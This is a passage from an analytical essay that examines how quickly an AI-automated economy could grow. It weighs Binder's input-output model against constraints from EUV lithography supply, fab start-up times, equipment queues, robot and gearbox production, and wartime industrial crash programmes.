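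The engineer acknowledges that the size of the speed-up is a guess. The estimate also covers only two or three years, and a fab takes two to four years to build, so hardly any fab started after such an AI arrived would open in time to count. The estimate is therefore mainly about how much more could be produced by existing fabs and those already under construction. Binder's estimate is about what happens after the chip industry has had time to expand, so both could be right.

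### Lithography machines

These machines print circuit patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The engineer says each one costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

The engineer's post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is right: ASML puts its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines. The quarterly figure probably covers lithography machines of every type, since ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new ones in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third.

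ASML plans to add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML had sold somewhat over 300 in total by the end of 2025, so these plans would increase the number in use by at least 20% a year.

With human workers and no AGI, the stock of the scarcest machine is already on course to grow faster than the 17–18% that the engineer expects for advanced chips *with* AGI and robots. Chip output may grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer generations of chips tend to need more EUV steps per wafer, but a baseline of 14% now looks low even so.

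It doesn't follow that lithography can keep up with Binder's economy. The engineer says they would change their mind if ASML went from making 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Growth at 0.6 a year would require almost exactly that, taking ASML from 65 machines a year to 216 over the same period.

ASML's plans are also better evidence about capacity than most growth figures, because buyers are already waiting. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company's planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it is investigating a further expansion. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030. ASML also has the money to expand, since it kept 57.5% of its third-quarter sales after production costs.

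So this industry plans to expand by roughly 30% a year when customers want everything it can make. It doesn't plan to grow faster partly because the mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss, which has to polish them to within a fraction of a nanometre and must build more polishing and measuring equipment before it can expand. Suppliers are also cautious, because one that expands for a boom may have to pay for idle workshops afterwards, and new workers need years to learn the skills.

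Full automation would remove the shortage of skilled people and possibly some of the caution, but it would still take time to build the equipment that makes the equipment. However, each step can be done for many machines at once. If one workshop can polish a set of mirrors in a year, ten workshops can polish ten sets. A nine-month assembly time is a lag of the kind already discussed. The engineer has a strong case that lithography would hold chips back for the first few years, but a much weaker case for a permanent limit. A permanent limit would require some part of the machine that the economy cannot reproduce, and the engineer doesn't name one.

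### Yield and processing time

Slow yield learning would reduce chip output more in a fast-growing economy than in ours, because about 45% of its fabs would be less than a year old. If a fab produces only half its eventual output in its first year, the industry would make 77% of what the same number of mature fabs could, and it would need about 30% more fabs to compensate. Those extra fabs would be a small addition to total capital if fabs are 1% of it.

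Copying an existing fab should also be easier than starting one with a new process. The engineer's one or two years apply to leading-edge fabs, which often have to learn a new process while they start up. Binder holds technology fixed, so each new fab could repeat a process already working elsewhere. Since the 1990s, Intel has had a policy of matching new fabs to an existing one in every detail it can control. In 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reached yields in its first Arizona fab comparable to those in Taiwan, before the fab had started volume production.

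A copy of an existing chip factory still takes time to start up, even when the technology is old. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips several generations behind the leading edge. Crews worked around the clock and finished the building in under two years, but volume production didn't begin until about ten months after the opening ceremony.

The time it takes to process a wafer matters less. Binder puts it at 90 days for an advanced chip and assumes that AI could cut this to 30, which may be too optimistic. Wafers spend much of the 90 days waiting between steps because the fab keeps its expensive machines busy, so cutting the wait would require spare machines. If the full 90 days remain, each chip arrives 60 days later than Binder assumes. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, this delay raises the capital needed for chips by about 10%.

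The delay would matter more if engineers had to develop a new process, because each experiment would take up to three months to produce a result, however quickly an AI could analyse it.

### Older chips, and how many chips the economy needs

Another reader asked Binder whether the worry was about advanced chips or chips in general, since EUV lithography might be hard to scale up but making more chips of older generations would be very doable. Older chips are no compromise for many of a robot's parts, because the chips that run motors and sensors already come from old production lines.

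Running the AI itself on chips made without EUV is harder, but also possible. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip in 2020, was made without EUV. It does the same kind of calculation about a third as fast as the later H100, the chip in Binder's server, and draws 400 watts instead of 700. Replacing H100s with A100s would therefore take about three times as many chips and nearly twice the electricity. Some of that gap comes from the A100's older design, so a new design for the same process should do better.

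Binder's test, which assumed tenfold costs for robots and computing, was in effect harsher than this, and it still gave a doubling time of a year and a half before accounting for lags.

The supply of machines also limits the fallback. Chips like the A100 need a different ASML machine, which prints with longer-wavelength light through a film of water and often needs several passes where EUV needs one. ASML can make around 130 of these machines in 2026 and plans the same 30% increases as for EUV. A sudden switch to older chips would create a new queue for these machines, but the economy would still have two ways to add computing power instead of one.

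An automated economy could begin to grow without waiting for new fabs, though the owners of existing AI chips would have to divert them from everything they do now. Binder's eight-chip server replaces about 16 workers per chip. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. By Binder's arithmetic, those could do the work of about 240 million people, more than the whole American workforce.

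That conclusion depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. If the requirement is at the top of his range, a hundred times higher, the same chips could replace only 2.4 million people, and fabs would be a serious constraint from the start.

I think the supply of EUV machines matters more than the time it takes to build a fab. With the central estimate, a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the commenter's guess about the fourth doubling looks reasonable. Four doublings would take a little over four and a half years, and the economy would by then be 16 times as large. If ASML kept adding 30% a year and no more, the number of EUV machines in use would have grown less than threefold. Chipmakers would have to move production from phones to AI, programmers would have to get more work out of each chip, or older chips would have to fill the gap.

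### Permits, queues and building time

Other kinds of capital have lead times as long as a fab's, or longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, ended the year with about 83 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved, which is about four years of production at the 20 gigawatts or so a year it planned to make from mid-2026. S&P Global found that mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 had taken nearly 18 years, on average, to get from discovery to production.

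With a lag of 18 years and *a* equal to 1, the lag formula gives growth of about 0.12 a year. But these figures mix very different kinds of delay.

A factory needs about three months to make a large transformer, according to Binder. For the rest of the 128-week wait, the order is in a queue and work on it hasn't started. Binder therefore leaves queues out of his lags and counts only fabrication and construction time.

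Leaving queueing time out of the lag is the right choice for calculating a maximum growth rate. The lag formula measures how long materials lie idle between leaving one factory and starting work in another, and an order in a queue ties up no materials. A queue forms because there are too few factories for the orders, and the input-output model already accounts for the resources needed to build enough factories. Adding the queue as a lag would count the same shortage twice.

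Suppose turbine makers can produce 20 gigawatts a year and orders suddenly jump to 40. If doubling the factories takes two years, 40 gigawatts of unfilled orders pile up. New customers then wait a year even though the factories have caught up, and the wait stays at a year until output exceeds orders. The length of the queue depends on how long it took to expand the factories, so we can infer very little from it about how long it takes to make a turbine.

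Binder's choice is misleading for the first years after full automation, when demand for transformers, turbines and lithography machines would jump as in this example and buyers would have to queue. Calculations of the transition should therefore include these queues, or at least limit how fast each supplier can expand.

Queues also tie up more capital when projects that depend on each other finish at different times. In late 2025 two data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood finished but empty because the local utility could not yet supply enough power. Their concrete and cables were idle capital, just as if construction had taken longer. Better planning would prevent most of this, since the owner could order the transformer first and pour the concrete later. Planners would know what they need in steady growth, but often wouldn't during an unexpected boom.

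Suppliers may also not want to expand. ASML has no rival in EUV, and turbine makers saw orders collapse after the boom around 2000. Companies like these may prefer long queues and high prices to building a factory they could regret. Binder's calculation assumes that capacity always grows with demand, which requires owners to be willing to expand as well as physically able to.

Permits need different treatment from queues. Binder excludes permit time because he is estimating what is physically possible, which is fair as long as the reader remembers that the estimate leaves this time out. A government in an arms race might approve a power plant in a day, while another might take as long as governments do now. Waiting for a permit also ties up fewer materials than waiting for concrete to harden, because developers usually commit most of their materials after approval.

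Building a mine usually takes only two or three of the 18 years. The rest goes to exploration, engineering studies, permits and raising finance. Some of that time is physical work rather than paperwork, because geologists have to drill a deposit many times before anyone knows its size and grade.

Binder's lags begin with construction, so they leave out the time needed to find new deposits. This omission hardly matters for the first doubling, because miners already know of enough copper. After that, they would have to find new deposits while demand kept growing, and at a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year, an economy becomes about 400 times as large in a decade. Prospecting would have to take months instead of years, or start long before anybody needed the metal.

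## Starting from today's economy instead of an ideal one

A country that automated all its work tomorrow would start with an economy that mostly serves consumers. In the United States, machinery makes up about 1% of output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Until the mix changed, the economy would be short of what it needs to expand production, so it couldn't reach the growth rates in the earlier sections.

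Imagine an economy with an output of $100 a year. People consume $80 of it, $15 replaces worn-out capital and $5 is new capital. After full automation, consumption stays at $80, and each $1 invested in making capital goods adds $1 a year to the output of those goods, after allowing for wear. The $5 then grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles about every eight months. But total output doesn't double until the $5 has become $105, which takes about three years. The second doubling takes about 13 months and the third about ten, and later ones get close to eight. The first doubling is slow because the fast-growing part, which grows at the same rate throughout, starts as only a twentieth of total output.

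### The turnpike theorem

Suppose a planner wants the country to make as many shoes as possible 20 years from now. The planner would do better to spend most of that time expanding steel mills, machine shops and power plants, in the proportions that let them grow fastest together, and to switch to building shoe factories only near the end. A planner who wanted aircraft instead would follow almost the same plan until the last few years.

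According to the turnpike theorem, the most efficient path over a long enough period stays close to the fastest-growing mix for most of the time, whatever the economy starts with and whatever the planner finally wants. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the idea in 1958 after American toll roads. As Panek (2022) explains, a driver takes local roads to a nearby town but the motorway to a distant one. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved a strong version for economies of Leontief's type. Tsukui later applied it to Japanese data, and Japan's government used the resulting model for planning.

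The turnpike theorem describes the route to the fastest-growing mix of production, but not how long it takes to get there, which depends on the numbers. It also applies only when the goal is distant. A government that wants as many drones as possible in two years would build drone factories at once and might never get near that mix. The standard version also assumes that technology stays fixed. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) examines how much of the theorem still holds when production methods change over time, as they surely would in an economy full of AI engineers.

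### Binder's transition model

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* quantifies the path from today's US economy. Binder merged the 398 sectors into 71 because the full set made the calculation impractically slow. Merging them lowers the maximum growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.71 a year.

At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to run and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its capital allows, and each sector's output must cover what other sectors use up, what wears out, what people consume and what goes into new capital. Consumption stays as it is now, and net exports stay constant. A computer searches for the plan that ends with the largest economy in the fastest-growing mix.

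The table shows how long each doubling of utilities takes. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, are the slowest of the sectors that growth depends on. The last row gives the doubling time that the economy eventually settles into.

| Utilities output | Current plant use | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
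| Balanced growth | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

Utilities are slow because they start large and need a lot of capital. Doubling them means building as many power plants and lines as the country already has, whereas doubling machinery means going from 1% of output to 2%. The capital also has to come from machine makers and builders, who are short of capacity at first.

Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, but each of the next two by only about five months. This is probably because construction equipment now stands idle for most of the week and power plants don't, so longer hours immediately raise capacity in the sectors that are scarcest at the start. Until there are many robots, people would have to staff the night shifts. Binder thinks factories might attract more workers during the boom, because investors would bid up the prices of machinery and other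 physical goods. Those workers would help, but an economy that depends on them is not fully automated, and Binder's calculation assumes a mature automated economy from the first day.

Tearing down what the economy no longer needs would save little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals. When Binder let the planner demolish any of this and reuse the parts, the first doubling of utilities came at most a few months sooner, even with perfect recovery. People are still using most of those assets, and a house contains little that is useful in a power plant. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, since they are under 2% of consumption.

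The result depends on the country. China invests about two-fifths of its output and makes more than half of the world's steel, so its mix is closer to the ideal one and its first doubling would probably come sooner.

### When has the economy doubled?

On Binder's path, machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take years. Consumption never doubles because Binder holds it constant, so a measure of the economy based on restaurants and hospitals would show no growth while the power supply rose eightfold.

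Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs it. It is a demanding measure because industry uses only about a quarter of US electricity. If homes, shops and offices use no more than before, industry's use has to grow about fivefold for the total to double. Machinery and metals output is a better guide to how soon an automated economy could outproduce a rival in weapons, and it doubles years earlier. When households get richer depends on when the planner, or whoever owns the machines, lets consumption rise.

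### Lags and saving

In the basic calculation, new capital starts work at once and people never get richer. Binder relaxes both assumptions. Each cell in the next table gives the times for the first and second doublings of utilities, in that order, at emergency use. The saving rate is the largest share of output that the economy may invest, including replacements for worn-out capital.

| Saving rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
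|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 years | 4.1, then 1.9 years | 5.6, then 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 years | 4.3, then 2.3 years | 5.8, then 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 years | 5.3, then 3.2 years | 6.7, then over 3.3 years |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by 1.7 years because utilities come late in the chain of expansion. Toolmakers have to expand before machine makers can, and machine makers have to expand before anyone can build power plants in large numbers. Each round has to wait for the one before, and no earlier projects are under way to fill the gap. By the second doubling, earlier projects are under way, and the same lag adds only half a year.

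Cutting the saving rate from the maximum to half of output delays the first doubling by only about two months, because machine makers and builders can't absorb much more investment at first. Saving more than roughly 70% of output doesn't speed it up further. Below 50%, the delay grows quickly. If people keep consuming 80% of output, roughly as Americans do now, the first doubling takes almost six years even without lags.

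Binder concludes that utilities would double in roughly four to five years across the most plausible combinations. That range assumes emergency use of plants. At current use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years before counting any lag, so a country that kept its present working hours would need longer.

Some of the other simplifications make growth look too fast, and others make it look too slow. The planner knows which products will be scarce in three years and orders the factories now. Real investors would have to guess, and they would face the queues for turbines and transformers described in the previous section. On the other hand, companies are already building power plants and data centres for AI, so the economy that first achieves full automation may start closer to the right mix than the 2017 economy was. Part 2 also keeps today's production methods. The leaner ones in *The AI Industrial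 Explosion — Part 3* should shorten the first doubling as well as the later ones.

### How fast robot makers could expand

At emergency use, the number of robots on Binder's path rises from near zero to 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Binder checked this against *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI based on counting factories and parts. In it, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world makes now and how fast production has been growing.

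| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month figure for humanoids. The starting number is tiny, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, since today's models do little useful work. They put more weight on the trend for four-legged robots, which inspect buildings and guard sites.

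In the next scenario, robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. For the first year or so, output could hardly rise above its trend, because the factories would not exist yet. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take 40,000 people, and running them would take perhaps 40,000 to 120,000.

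The number of plants is less certain than it sounds because it is based mainly on one small factory, which has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but now makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume its output will reach 6,000 a year, which would be as many humanoids per square foot as car plants make vehicles. At the factory's present output, the same calculation gives at least 240 plants.

They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. If production climbed steadily from 200,000 a year to that higher range and doubled once more in the fourth year, there would be about 12 to 22 million humanoids by the end of that year. Binder's 20 million is near the top of this range.

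The agreement is less close than it looks because the forecasts cover different economies. Binder models the United States alone, with machines doing all the work, while Denain and Rivière consider the whole world, with human engineers and managers in charge and no help from the new robots. On Binder's path, the US alone would have to match the more ambitious forecast for the entire world, though with far more capable help.

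### A gearbox as a bottleneck

Denain and Rivière also compared how many of each part a typical humanoid needs with how many the world makes. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, compact gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

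| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The ceiling in the first row, for example, is the world's annual output of about 3 million planetary reducers divided by the six in each robot. Most other parts are far more plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. All these ceilings are too high in one respect, because they assume that robot makers could buy the entire supply. More dexterous hands would lower them further. A robot with hands like those of Tesla's latest Optimus might need three times as many reducers, although simple grippers are good enough for many warehouse and factory jobs.

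Half a million humanoids a year is 30 times present production, so even at the current pace of growth robot makers would take about two and a half years to get there. By then, reducer supply should allow more than that. Reducers need to be accurate only to micrometres, while chips need nanometres, and gear factories don't need clean rooms. Suppliers already plan to double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand surges, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

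To have 20 million robots by the fourth year, the economy would probably have to be making around 10 million a year, about 20 times what the present supply of reducers allows. Reducers could well limit robot production for the first few years and then stop limiting it, because gear makers mostly need steel and machine tools, which have payback times of weeks, and the supply of reducers isn't fixed like that of cesium. Binder's 71 sectors can't show this temporary shortage because they group reducers with other machinery.

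A shortage of robots would also do less damage in these years than a shortage of electricity. Existing workers could at least maintain the factories' present output until the robots arrived, but they couldn't make up for missing power plants.

### Crash programmes

Governments have sometimes tried to expand an industry as fast as possible. Denain and Rivière collected several cases and compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column converts the later growth factor into a doubling time.

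| Programme | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
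| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière infer from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. For drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms, that would mean doubling every 10 to 16 months. The range excludes the cases at both extremes. Synthetic rubber accelerated far more, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become a large industry. Drone production accelerated by a factor of only 1.2, even during a war.

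These cases are good evidence that makers of complicated goods can double their output in less than a year, and keep doing so for several years. Like the rapid growth of solar panels and smartphones, they are much weaker evidence about a whole economy, because each programme took its inputs from elsewhere. American car companies stopped making cars and built tanks and aircraft with steel, machine tools and workers that already existed. Drone makers bought motors and batteries from a far larger consumer industry. Official figures put US real GDP growth at about 19% in 1942, the fastest year of the war. An economy growing at that pace doubles in four years, while fighter production was doubling in eight months.

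The 19% isn't a limit for an automated economy either. The United States ran short of workers during the war and used much of its new output to fight, so little of it went into building more factories. Robots would remove the labour shortage, and heavy reinvestment would direct more output into factories. No historical programme has tried to expand every sector at once for its own sake, and the evidence for that case still comes from the input-output tables.

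Some forecasts for robots rely on the same kind of diversion. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the 90 million cars made worldwide each year, which together weigh 135 billion kilograms. If car plants could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they could make about a billion a year, perhaps within five years. If the plants could not be converted, getting from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. This comparison by weight leaves out the parts that cars don't have. A billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times the current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, and car plants have no better supply of those than anyone else. Todd does warn that another input, such as a particular sensor, might be the bottleneck.

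### When part of the economy grows alone

One part of an economy might be able to grow without every other sector keeping pace, if it can draw on the rest. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a 2026 post by a manufacturing engineer, makes this case against the common calculation that if AI automates 80% of the economy and the other 20% can't grow, output can rise at most fivefold. The engineer answers, much as Binder does about doctors and babysitters, that manufacturing can grow tenfold without ten times as many lawsuits. A group of automated mines and factories that mostly supply each other could grow by itself, buying the few things it can't make, such as chips and rare earths, from outside.

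Binder's simplest model of the transition works this way. Investors divert a share *s* of today's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the maximum rate *g*. If a dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of capital, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

(1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

US private investment in physical capital, including housing, is about 13% of GDP. Binder calculates that total output would double in about five years if all of that went into the automated sector, and in twelve years if only 0.1% of GDP did. With the smaller investment, the sector starts 130 times smaller, but it makes up the difference in about seven doublings, at roughly one a year.

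This formula is in dollars, so it assumes that investors can buy whatever they want at today's prices. They can while the automated sector is small. But with 13% of GDP to spend, mostly on machines and construction, they would soon outbid other buyers and push prices up. The 71-sector model captures this shortage. A small, secretive or unpopular automated sector could therefore grow surprisingly far before it faced the shortage, but a national programme would face it in the first year.

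The engineer's argument has the same weakness. Suppose an automated sector doubles every year and the supply of some chip it needs grows by 20% a year. If the sector starts by buying 1% of the chips, it can keep doubling for nine years, by which time it is about 500 times as large. If it starts with 10%, it can keep doubling for four and a half years. After that it can grow no faster than the chip supply, unless it uses fewer chips per unit of output or makes its own. Chips would become harder to afford well before then, because the sector pays for them by selling its output, and as it grows, its sales push down the price of that output while its purchases push up the price of chips.

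Commenters on the post raised another difficulty: how large such a sector would have to be. Almost every product is within a few supply-chain steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, and a factory needs thousands of different parts. One reader thought a self-contained group of industries would have to be at least as big as the economy of a large country. The engineer agreed that it would be very big but expected it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The engineer also conceded that a limit like the fivefold one would hold at first, until enough of the supply chains had closed.

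Binder writes that the autonomous sector needs no inputs from the rest of the economy. That describes the sector once it can make everything it uses. In the early years it would need many inputs from outside, and it could grow quickly because the rest of the economy was so much larger. By the time it has doubled the economy's output, it is as large as the rest of the economy. Any input it still can't make then has to come from suppliers that are together no larger than itself. If it starts making that input, the payback time of the new factories helps determine its own growth rate.
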